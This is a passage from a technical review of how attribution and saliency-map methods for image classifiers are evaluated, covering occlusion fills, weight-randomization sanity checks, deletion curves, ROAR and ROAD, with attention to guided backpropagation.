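Blur alters the image less than the other common fills, but it may remove too little. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a good classifier can often use what remains and the surroundings to make up for the detail lost in a small blurred region. In the step-signal network, blurring the step into a ramp between positions 3 and 6 leaves the score at exactly 2.

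Another option is to fill the removed area with plausible content. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) replaces the grey fill in sliding-patch occlusion and in LIME with content from a generative model, and leaves the rest of both methods unchanged. The altered images are more natural, but if the patch covers one wheel of a car, the generative model may well paint another wheel. The classifier's score then stays the same, and the wheel appears not to matter.

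These fills correspond to two meanings of "absent" that Sarpong and Commey distinguish. In the first, reference values replace the region, whatever surrounds it, as with a single grey fill. In the second, the region's contents are unknown, so one averages the output over everything that could plausibly be there given the rest of the image. Generated fills approximate this average. The two meanings agree in general only if the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent. What an occlusion map measures therefore depends partly on the fill value, so a report that omits it is incomplete.

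Shapley averaging doesn't remove this difficulty. It averages over many combinations of present and absent regions, and the absent regions still have to be filled with something. Most combinations are missing far more of the image than a single grey square covers, so they are less like a real photograph. Ablation inside the network has a similar problem, because setting one feature map to zero while keeping the others may create a state that no photograph produces.

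### The price of many runs

A gradient map or a guided backpropagation map takes one run forwards and one backwards. Perturbation needs a run for each altered image.

| Method | What it removes | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch, 64 pixels wide, in steps of 8 | One square at a time | 441 |
| Sliding patch, 35 pixels wide, in steps of 1 | One square at a time | 36,100 |
| LIME | Random sets of superpixels | 1,000 by default |
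| RISE | Random sets of coarse cells | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Meaningful perturbation | A learned smooth region | 300, each with a backward pass |
| Ablation-CAM | One feature map at a time | 512 for VGG-16 |
| Greedy search over 64 regions | Growing sets of regions | 2,080 |

The figures for the sliding patch assume an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for 50 superpixels, which have about 10¹⁵ possible combinations, so methods estimate the values from random orders. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception network. Faster hardware has reduced computing times, but the amount of computation still leads users to choose fewer and larger regions, which produce coarser maps.

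Learned masks have features of both families. Fong and Vedaldi's method calculates a gradient at each of its 300 steps, so it needs access to the inside of the network. But it produces a region rather than a gradient map, and anyone can repeat the removal of that region and check the effect.

### Comparisons on the same network

Ancona and colleagues compared occlusion with gradient-based methods on the same networks and images. For each image, they drew a hundred random sets of pixels of each size, added up the scores in each set and compared the total with the change in output when those pixels were set to zero. Single-pixel occlusion perfectly predicts the effect of removing one pixel, because its score is defined as that effect. Its predictions became worse in every experiment as the sets grew, and Integrated Gradients and a related method captured the joint effects of pixels better.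 On Inception v3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel counted for or against the class. Ancona and colleagues left out guided backpropagation because it applies only to networks with ReLUs.

*Towards Transparent AI Systems* (Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2016) compared guided backpropagation directly with occlusion, using human attention as the standard. The network it tested answers questions about photographs. The human data covered 1,374 question-image pairs and recorded which parts of a blurred photograph people chose to sharpen in order to answer. The rank correlation with these data was 0.292 for guided backpropagation and 0.173 for occlusion, compared with 0.623 between people.

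This result doesn't show that guided backpropagation was the more faithful method. A network may use different parts of the image than people do, and a map that outlined the main objects regardless of the question could still do well. Goyal and colleagues also reduced all maps to 14 by 14 values before comparing them, so the fine lines didn't affect the comparison. Occlusion may also have been at a disadvantage, because Goyal and colleagues covered one cell of a 16 by 16 grid at a time, which rarely hides a whole object. They also ignored the sign of the change in the answer's probability, so a cell counted as important even if covering it made the answer more probable.

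A comparison that includes DeconvNet gives the opposite order. Petsiuk and colleagues checked whether the highest point of each map fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. For VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2007, it did in 87.3% of cases for RISE and 75.5% for DeconvNet. On a harder dataset with many objects per image, the figures were 50.7% and 38.6%. The DeconvNet figures come from an earlier paper on the same networks. This test also rewards finding the object, as Petsiuk and colleagues stress.

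Fong and Vedaldi covered the rear bumper of a truck, which another backward method, contrastive excitation backpropagation, had highlighted. This raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, while covering a box chosen with the help of their own mask lowered it significantly. They selected this single example, but it shows how a finite change to the image can contradict a plausible highlight.

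Newer comparisons mostly omit guided backpropagation. Stefani and colleagues give its formula but test only Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM on their convolutional network. Karimzadeh and colleagues compared their contours with two gradient-based methods, a Grad-CAM variant, and learned smooth masks, using 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. Of the contours' total score, 78% fell inside the human annotation, against 63% for Integrated Gradients. On a measure of how well the scores matched the effect of changing the image, the contours reached 0.050, Integrated Gradients 0.070 and the smooth masks 0.091. All three values are close to zero, and Integrated Gradients predicted the network's response better than the contours did, although less of its score fell on the object.

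## Tests that randomize the network

Comparing guided backpropagation with occlusion can't show which of them reflects the network, since both maps may be wrong. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers and computing the map again. This test needs neither a second method nor a known right answer. Everything the network learned is in the trained weights, so a map that stays the same can't explain what the network learned.

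A gradient map of a linear model trivially passes a weight-randomization test because the map consists of the model's weights. If the output is 2a − b, the map is (2, −1). Replacing the weights with random values of 0.3 and 1.1 changes the map to (0.3, 1.1).

The test can only rule methods out. A map that stays the same when the network is randomized is useless for finding mistakes in a trained network, because an untrained one would give the same picture. But a map that changes may still be wrong, since pure noise also changes every time. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet.

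### Three ways to undo the training

In the cascading version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of the top layer, which computes the logits, with random ones and compared the maps. They then randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others.

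The third version still trains the network, but on images whose labels have been shuffled, so the labels are unrelated to what the images show. Training continued until the network gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. It could do this only by memorizing them, and it did no better than guessing on new images.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran the weight tests on Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs, randomizing the network's weights in 17 steps. It also ran the tests on a small convolutional network and a small fully connected one, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The shuffled-label test used only the small networks.

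Four scores measured how similar the maps were before and after:

- SSIM
- rank correlation of the pixel values
- rank correlation of their absolute values, which ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class
- correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarize the directions of the edges in each part of a picture

They calibrated the scores by comparing the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four scores were close to 0, so a high score indicates real similarity.

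### What happened to the maps

| | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more disconnected patches |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Changed, but still covered most of the digit |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | No separate finding in the main text |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Object still visible, signs scrambled | Object still visible, signs changed |

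Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized, or which single layer was. In one example, an Inception v4 network had learned to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights.

Nie and colleagues' theory predicts most of this. But trained convolutional layers, unlike random ones, remove much of the background, so "no change" is too strong for a photograph with a busy background. An X-ray has little background to remove, which may be why the two maps looked so alike.

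Guided Grad-CAM failed although Grad-CAM passed, because its lines come from guided backpropagation.

The result for Grad-CAM is less clear than it appears in the table. On Inception v3, its maps were among those that changed least by SSIM, along with those from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. This may be an artifact of the score, because SSIM compares small windows, here 5 pixels wide, and an enlarged Grad-CAM map is nearly flat within such a window. Two nearly flat windows of similar brightness count as alike even if the maps highlight different objects.

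### A drawing made without a network

Adebayo and colleagues used an edge detector as a control. It has no weights or training data, so changes to a classifier cannot affect its output. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps that most resembled the edge detector's output, and they also responded least to randomization.

They argue that the danger is confirmation bias. In a photograph of a bird, many of the sharpest edges lie on the bird. Someone who expects the classifier to use the beak and the wings will find both in the edge detector's drawing, even though that drawing can't contain any information about the classifier.

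A map that resembles an edge detector's output isn't necessarily wrong, because a network that relied on contours should have a map of contours. Randomizing the weights helps to check whether the network did rely on them. If it did, the lines should change when the trained weights are replaced, but in guided backpropagation maps they mostly stayed.

Edges can also survive in maps that pass the test. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* counts SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, among the methods that pass. Yet as the layers became random, its map came to resemble the output of a noisy edge detector rather than complete noise.

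### Shuffled labels are weaker evidence

With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but were still positive over most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues warn that such a map would look plausible to anyone judging it by eye.

Highlighting the digit was less clearly a mistake. An MNIST image is black apart from the strokes, so a network that memorizes random labels can only use the strokes to tell images apart. A faithful map of that network would also highlight strokes, though perhaps different ones. The result shows that one can't tell from a plausible map whether the network learned anything useful. The weight test is stronger evidence that the map doesn't depend on the network.

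### Why an occlusion map has to follow the network

Occlusion only runs the network on altered images and records the logits. A patch's score is how far the logit falls when the patch covers part of the image, such as the cat's face, so if randomizing the weights changes that drop, the score changes by the same amount. The values in a guided backpropagation map aren't tied to the logits in this way, so the logits can change completely while the map stays nearly the same.

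The same reasoning applies to other perturbation-based explanations, as long as they measure the output. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) ran the cascading test on maps made by masking parts of the image. The maps became less similar to the originals as more layers were randomized.

However, the values in an occlusion map can change without making the map look different. Suppose an image has four pixels, two of them black, and the logit is a weighted sum of the pixels. Occlusion covers one pixel at a time with black.

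| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Drop with trained weights 2, 1, −1, 4 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Drop with random weights −1, −2, 1, 3 | 0 | −6 | 3 | 0 |

The scores differ, but both maps highlight the two bright pixels and leave the rest blank, because covering black pixels with black doesn't change the output of any network. If the display ignores signs, both maps show the same object. In this linear case, occlusion is identical to gradient × input, so it would have the same visual weakness on MNIST. Filling with grey would avoid the problem here, since covering the black pixels would then change the logit.

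Following the outputs also doesn't make the map a correct account of the original photograph, since the patch itself can affect the score.

### When the image causes the failure

Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by a factor that comes from the image alone. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed this factor and repeated the cascading test on an Inception network. From the third randomized layer on, the maps looked random, and their SSIM with the original was almost half that of the usual version. The outline that survived randomization in the usual version was therefore largely a copy of the input.

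They also tested BERT, a language model, on judging whether sentences were positive or negative. The Integrated Gradients scores changed after randomization, even with the input factor. Each word's score sums many internal values, whose positive and negative contributions tend to cancel, so little of the input's structure remains. A method that fails the test on images can therefore pass it on text.

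This explanation applies to Integrated Gradients and should also apply to gradient × input, but it doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, which has no input factor to remove. Kokhlikyan and colleagues, citing Sixt and colleagues, attribute the failures of guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM to the way these methods modify the gradient. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) had earlier proposed a fix for gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation, rather than for guided backpropagation. The modified versions lost much of the outline of a bird or a digit that the originals had kept.

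### When the task causes the failure

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) defend guided backpropagation more directly in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit. A trained network should also respond to it, because it determines the label. The saliency maps for the two networks can therefore agree even if the method is sensitive to the weights. Most ImageNet photographs also have one centred object, so the same could happen there.

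In their terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network has learned and which images appear in the test. They therefore propose to average over tasks:

effect on image x = sum over tasks t of probability(t given x) × (map from the network trained on t − map from a random network)

They then designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In the first task, they deleted the bottom half of each digit with 50% probability, and the network had to classify each image as complete or incomplete. For complete digits, the guided backpropagation maps from the trained and random networks clearly differed.

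In the second experiment, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

The third task used pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon. One picture in each pair came from five classes that determined the label, and the other came from five classes that never did. A ResNet-18 trained further on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, while the maps from a random network and from the same ResNet-18 before the extra training highlighted both pictures.

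These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. The evidence is only example maps, but they are hard to explain any other way. This evidence doesn't overturn the finding for ordinary classifiers. One artificial task can make the average over tasks differ from zero, but someone explaining an ImageNet classifier needs a map that depends on that classifier's training.

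The third task is also easier than the photograph of the cat and the boxer. The baboon never affects the label, so the network can learn to stop responding to it in its convolutional layers. Experiments by Nie and colleagues on partly trained networks indicate that guided backpropagation reflects what those layers respond to. In the photograph, each animal affects some logit, so the layers have to respond to both, and the map has to separate them by class.

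Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that the test may be "too weak" as a necessary condition. On their tasks, the gradient map and guided backpropagation both pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer either.

### Similarity scores that favour noise

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, question the use of the test to rank methods. Their first objection concerns SSIM. For two patches A and B, one from each map, part of the score is

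(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where C is a small constant. The covariance is near zero if the patches are unrelated, so pure noise gets almost the best possible result.

Suppose a map consists of a fixed drawing with variance 1, which randomization doesn't affect, plus new noise each time. Without noise, the score is 1. If the noise also has variance 1, the covariance is still 1 but each map's variance is 2, so the score falls to 2/4, or 0.5 (ignoring C). With noise of variance 9, the score is 2/20, or 0.1, and the map would appear to pass the test easily even though the drawing hasn't changed.

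Rank correlation and squared error have the same weakness. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for both in the 2022 version of the paper. When they scaled the maps to a common size, the squared error for gradient maps and Integrated Gradients was close to 2, the value expected for two unrelated maps with an average of zero.

The speckle in a gradient map is the true derivative, not an arbitrary pattern, and it changes because randomizing the network changes the function. But SSIM doesn't measure how much of that change a user could interpret, so a lower score doesn't make the gradient map a better explanation than guided backpropagation.

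### What top-down randomization preserves

The second objection is that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues found this pattern with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation on VGG-16. When they randomized everything above layer 12, the maps still marked the outline of a fish and left out the water.

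Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit has random weights and two equally sized groups of inputs, with every value in the first group at least five times as large as any in the second. By their Theorem 2, when the strong group pushes the unit up, the chance that the weak group pushes it up at least as much is no more than about 6%. The places most active below the random layers therefore usually still dominate the output.

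Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer in ResNet-34, the new logits were still clearly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should therefore change only partly, and a method could score better by adding noise.

Neither objection explains the main result on guided backpropagation. Noise lowers similarity, so it can't explain why these maps stayed so similar. The argument about intact lower layers doesn't apply when every layer is random, and the X-ray maps looked the same even then. Binder and colleagues don't dispute that an explanation should respond to the weights, but they recommend using the test only to check whether a map changes at all, and combining it with other tests. They also report that guided backpropagation did better than gradient maps when they blurred the highlighted regions, so a ranking based on randomization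 can contradict one based on changing the image.

### Repaired versions of the test

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two repairs, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024) describes in more detail. The first, Smooth MPRT ("model parameter randomisation test"), averages each method's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. Similarity rose strongly for gradient-based methods, as expected if noise had made them seem more sensitive to randomization, but barely changed for guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains only a small part of the differences between methods.

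The order of randomization had a larger effect. Guided backpropagation maps changed more when Hedström and colleagues started from the bottom layer than when they started from the top, and the differences between methods shrank. This fits the earlier finding that a random first layer blurs the map. But both orders end with the same kind of fully random network, so the order can't change the final comparison, and it had little effect on which methods ranked highest.

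The second repair, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into 100 bins and calculates the entropy of this histogram, which is low if most pixels have similar values and high if the values are spread out. The score is the relative increase after full randomization:

score = (entropy with random weights − entropy with trained weights) / entropy with trained weights

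An increase from 2 to 3 gives a score of 0.5. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient map and SmoothGrad, contrary to the original result.

The reversal only partly restores the case for guided backpropagation. The histogram records how often each value occurs but not where, so shuffling all the pixels of a map would leave its entropy unchanged. Guided backpropagation may do well because a trained network gives thin lines on an empty background, while a random one returns more of the photograph. This would confirm Nie and colleagues' finding that training affects the map, but it would not show that the lines mark what the decision depends on.

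In some settings, the new measure also ranked Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation below the random values used as a control, though by small margins. Hedström and colleagues checked the reliability of all three tests and found average scores from 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect. The repaired versions usually scored higher than the original, but not always significantly.

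In their experiments, the output of every method, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree, so all of them pass if any change is enough. All of them also scored poorly in absolute terms.

The result also depends on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) tested a smoothed form of guided backpropagation on networks that draw boxes around objects. In one example, which explained the right-hand edge of a box, the method failed the randomization test on Faster R-CNN, one of the detectors. Someone using guided backpropagation on a new network therefore can't rely on a result from another network, but can repeat the test by randomizing the weights and computing the map again.

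More recent work still uses the original test, and sometimes concludes more from a pass than the test can support. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the built-in maps of a transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. The maps changed greatly when the weights were randomized. The paper takes this low similarity to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but random noise would have produced low similarity too.

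## Tests that delete the highlighted pixels

An attribution map that changes when someone randomizes the network may still highlight the wrong pixels. Deletion tests check for this error. The map ranks the pixels of an image, and if the ranking reflects what the network depends on, removing the top-ranked pixels should damage the prediction more than removing any others.

### Pixel flipping and deletion curves

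The original version, pixel flipping, inverted the pixels of black-and-white images in the order given by the map. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and filled the squares with random values, starting with the one that the map ranked highest. After 100 squares, which cover 15.7% of the image, they averaged the loss:

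score = average over images and steps of (class score of the original image − class score at that step)

A better ranking makes the class score fall sooner, so this average is higher.

The researchers used 5,040 images from each of three collections. LRP did best on all three, and DeconvNet came second, well ahead of a random order. On one collection of scenes, the gradient map did worse than a random order. Several of the researchers had also developed LRP, although the test doesn't use LRP's rules. They did not test guided backpropagation. Because their test removes a whole square at a time, it can't show whether a thin line inside the square mattered.

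Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, introduced a widely used variant with two curves. The deletion curve plots the class probability against the share of the image removed, and a smaller area under it is better. The insertion curve starts with everything removed and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under it is better.

Suppose a network gives "tiger cat" a probability of 0.9, of which the face contributes 0.5, the ears 0.3, the body 0.1 and the wall behind the cat nothing. Two maps rank these four parts differently.

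| Order of removal | Start | 1 part gone | 2 gone | 3 gone | 4 gone | Area under the deletion curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, ears, body, wall | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Wall, face, body, ears | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.51 |

The area is the average height of the curve when straight lines join the points. The insertion areas are 0.66 for the first ranking and 0.39 for the second, so the first does better on both tests. The tests have to agree here because the parts contribute independently, so each ranking's deletion and insertion areas add up to 0.9. When parts can replace each other, like the two wheels of a car, deletion and insertion can favour different maps.

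### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar image

As with occlusion, a fall in a deletion curve may reflect an unnatural image rather than lost evidence. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So only about 13 of the 76 lost points reflected missing information.

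Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has three steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Lower accuracy indicates a better map. Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, for a total of 2,700. As controls, they used a random ranking and the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, neither of which depends on the network. They also tested SmoothGrad and a variant, SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps of the noisy copies before averaging them.

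| Accuracy after removing the top 90% | Birdsnap | Food-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65% | 84.54% | 76.68% |
| Random ranking | 38.12% | 68.37% | 63.53% |
| Sobel edge filter | 44.33% | 69.58% | 65.94% |
| Gradient map | 56.08% | 78.36% | 66.75% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76% | 75.69% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradient maps | 12.40% | 8.34% | 11.09% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on guided backpropagation | 5.21% | 24.95% | 15.53% |

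Guided backpropagation did worse than both controls on all three datasets. At 10% removal it was slightly better than the random ranking, but worse from 30% onwards. Plain SmoothGrad didn't help the gradient map on Birdsnap, where accuracy stayed at 65.02%. Squaring before averaging made a large difference for both methods.

Guided backpropagation's poor result depends partly on how the ranking treats negative values. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive to the most negative. In the earlier example of a step in brightness, the map had −1 on one side of the step and +1 on the other. A signed ranking removes the positive side first, then the flat areas, and finally the negative side, so the last 10% of pixels would lie right beside the contours. The ImageNet results fit this explanation. A network trained on only the top-ranked 10% of pixels reached 71.03% accuracy, and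 one trained on only the bottom-ranked 10% reached 70.38%, while a random 10% gave about 63.5%. Squaring the map, so that the ranking ignores signs, improved guided backpropagation by 8.43 points at 90% removal. Squared maps from all the basic methods did slightly better than the random ranking, so "worse than random" describes the signed ranking fairly, but not the lines themselves.

### What retraining measures

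Retraining replaces the network that the map was supposed to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been irrelevant, or other pixels may contain the same information. Suppose a network recognises a bird by its head and ignores its tail. A map that highlights the head is correct, but a network retrained on images without the head can learn to use the tail, so the map scores poorly.

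Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to illustrate the benefit of retraining. Of 16 features, four contained a weak signal mixed with a strong nuisance, and the other 12 contained only the nuisance and some noise. They removed the 12 first, which they considered the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

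However, a linear model fitted to such data gives weight to the 12 features because they help it cancel the nuisance, as the second input does in the model of Kindermans and colleagues. Removing them damages the original model because it depended on them. The test without retraining correctly detected this dependence, while ROAR correctly identified where the data contain the signal.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; latest version 2026) proves that a map can improve its ROAR score by losing all information about the network. In its example, an image consists of two coin tosses and the label is the first one. A map that correctly indicates which coin the model relies on points to each coin half the time. A classifier retrained without the indicated coin can still be right 75% of the time. Because the first coin is the label, a map that always points to it, whatever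 the model does, reduces this to 50%, which is a better ROAR score.

### The shape of the removed area

ROAR scores also depend on whether the removed pixels are scattered or form a block. Song and colleagues compared two ways of removing pixels at random from CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. Neither method uses information about the network.

| Accuracy after retraining | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
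|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered random pixels | 75.56% | 70.99% | 61.95% |
| One random rectangle | 65.86% | 28.15% | 5.33% |

When the removed pixels are scattered, most of the missing content can be inferred from their neighbours, while a large rectangle can hide a whole object. Hooker and colleagues used a scattered random ranking as their control, which was easy to beat for any method that removes compact areas. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared appeared to remove whole objects. Its low accuracies may therefore come partly from finding the right place and partly from the shape of the removed area. Comparing it with a random rectangle, or with the same mask moved elsewhere in the image, would help to separate the two effects.

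The mask can also reveal the class directly. If the removed pixels all have the same colour, a network can detect which ones are gone, and if they outline a bird, it can recognise the shape. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images into their ten classes from the masks alone. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

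They divide the class information in an altered image into three terms:

information in the altered image = information in the remaining pixels, given the mask + information in the mask − information the mask would add to the altered image

With a fixed fill colour, the last term is close to zero because the mask is visible in the altered image. All the information the mask gives about the class then counts against the map.

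This may have affected guided backpropagation in ROAR. On Birdsnap, accuracy rose from 55.47% with half the pixels removed to 59.76% with 90% removed. The pixels left at 90% are a subset of those left at 50%, so they can't contain more information, but the shape of the mask can. Easier training could also explain some of the rise.

### ROAD

Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD (RemOve And Debias), which makes the mask hard to see by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each get a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbours are also missing, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the averaging. Because the altered images look more natural, ROAD doesn't retrain the network.

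On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues checked whether removing the most important pixels first ranked eight methods the same way as removing the least important first. With a fixed fill colour and retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. With the new fill, it was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. The new fill also made rankings with and without retraining agree much better, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. On the larger photographs of Food-101, however, without retraining, the rankings from the two orders of removal agreed slightly less with the new fill than with a fixed colour.

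Plain guided backpropagation did badly in both orders, while its squared and averaged version was among the best. This matches the pattern in ROAR, so mask leakage can't be the only reason the plain version scored poorly.

A mask's shape can still affect the result even when the mask is hard to see. Song and colleagues found that blurring a map, which can't add information about the network, improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. Some of this improvement may be legitimate, because averaging noisy neighbouring values can give a better estimate of a region's importance. But that can't explain the difference between the rectangle and the scattered pixels.

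*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) removes the leak differently, by deleting patches chosen without regard to the image or its class. The mask therefore can't contain information about the class. The paper also matches the training images to the test images exactly. However, its results apply only to networks trained on images with missing patches.

### Why contours are hard to delete

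An edge is a difference between two areas, so removing the pixels along it may not remove the edge. ROAD's fill can turn a step in brightness into a ramp, and the earlier one-filter network scores the ramp as highly as the step. In a photograph, filling the pixels with a fixed colour redraws the contour in that colour. Even if a network depended entirely on contours, a perfect map of them could therefore do badly in a deletion test.

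Smooth maps had an advantage in ROAR tests on CIFAR-10. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy didn't fall for guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, which learn a smooth mask, did best. The paper's own method did slightly worse than these two until the researchers smoothed its maps, after which it did about as well. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Grad-CAM did much better than most other methods under ROAR.

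### Whether the tests favour perturbation

Perturbation methods have a more direct advantage. If a deletion test uses the same patches and fill value as an occlusion map, no other map can do better on the first step, because the occlusion map already records how much the model's output drops when each patch is removed. Another map may do better on later steps, because the effect of removing a patch can depend on which others are already gone, as in the digit experiment of Ancona and colleagues.

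Methods that search for sets of regions can keep the advantage for longer. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* uses two quantities to choose a set of regions S:

- sufficiency = class probability when only S is visible
- necessity = 1 − class probability when S is missing

Sufficiency is the height of the insertion curve at S, and necessity is 1 minus the height of the deletion curve. The main experiments maximise sufficiency, then compare methods by insertion and deletion curves. The paper describes this as optimising quantities aligned with faithfulness, and reports that such search methods get the best insertion and deletion scores. In one example, the search raised the area under the insertion curve from 0.772 to 0.889. The comparison on image classifiers includes RISE and the gradient map, but not guided backpropagation.

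This can be fair, because a method that measures dependence should do better than one that doesn't when the question is which regions the output depends on. In the same paper's test of hallucinated answers, applying a single mask corrected 94.44% of cases for one vision-language model and 96.00% for another. Someone who wants to change an output by hiding part of an image needs this kind of map. But the method and the test can also share an error. If a fill value creates false evidence, a search may select regions that produce it, and a test with the same fill value will count that as success.

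The bias doesn't always favour perturbation. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) compared 12 methods, including guided backpropagation, occlusion and RISE. They kept only the pixels whose importance stayed stable when they added noise to the image, then deleted the most important of these and measured a ResNet-18's confidence. Among maps computed at the pixels, those from RISE and LRP led to the steepest falls in confidence. Hardly any pixels in the guided backpropagation maps were stable, so there was little to delete and the result for that method is uninformative.

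Anani and colleagues also stopped the backward pass at the last spatial layer and enlarged the result to the size of the image. Guided backpropagation then produced a grid-like pattern that located the right object no better than chance, but deleting the pixels it highlighted made the model's confidence fall steeply. They suggest that the grid disrupted the prediction without marking relevant regions. A pattern can therefore score well on a test without retraining merely because deleting it makes the image strange.

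None of these curves shows whether a map distinguishes one class from another. Deleting the guided backpropagation lines from the photograph of the cat and the boxer would probably lower the probability of "tiger cat", so the map would score well even though many of the lines belong to the dog. For such cases, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, propose deleting the regions that supposedly favour class B over class A and measuring the probability of A minus the probability of B at each step. If the map is good, the difference should shift in favour of A. They report consistent trends with black, blurred and noisy fills, which suggests that the choice of fill need not change how methods compare on their tests.

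## Tests where the evidence is known in advance

Deletion tests score a map by what happens when pixels are removed, so anything odd about the altered images affects the result. An experimenter can instead design the images or the network to know beforehand which pixels can matter, then check whether the maps highlight those pixels.

A map can fail such a test by marking features that had no influence on the network's output or by missing features that did. If a network recognises ripe tomatoes by their red surface and ignores the stalk, a map makes the first error when it outlines the stalk and the second when it leaves the red surface blank. Guided backpropagation is at risk of both errors because it tends to return outlines whether or not they matter and to return little from plain surfaces. Most of the tests can detect only the first error.

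A network trained on designed images may ignore some of the designed features or use others that the experimenter didn't intend. For this reason, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set the network's weights by hand in *AttributionLab*. Other researchers train networks in the usual way, then test what the output depends on by adding or removing a feature and seeing whether the predictions change.

### Objects that don't matter

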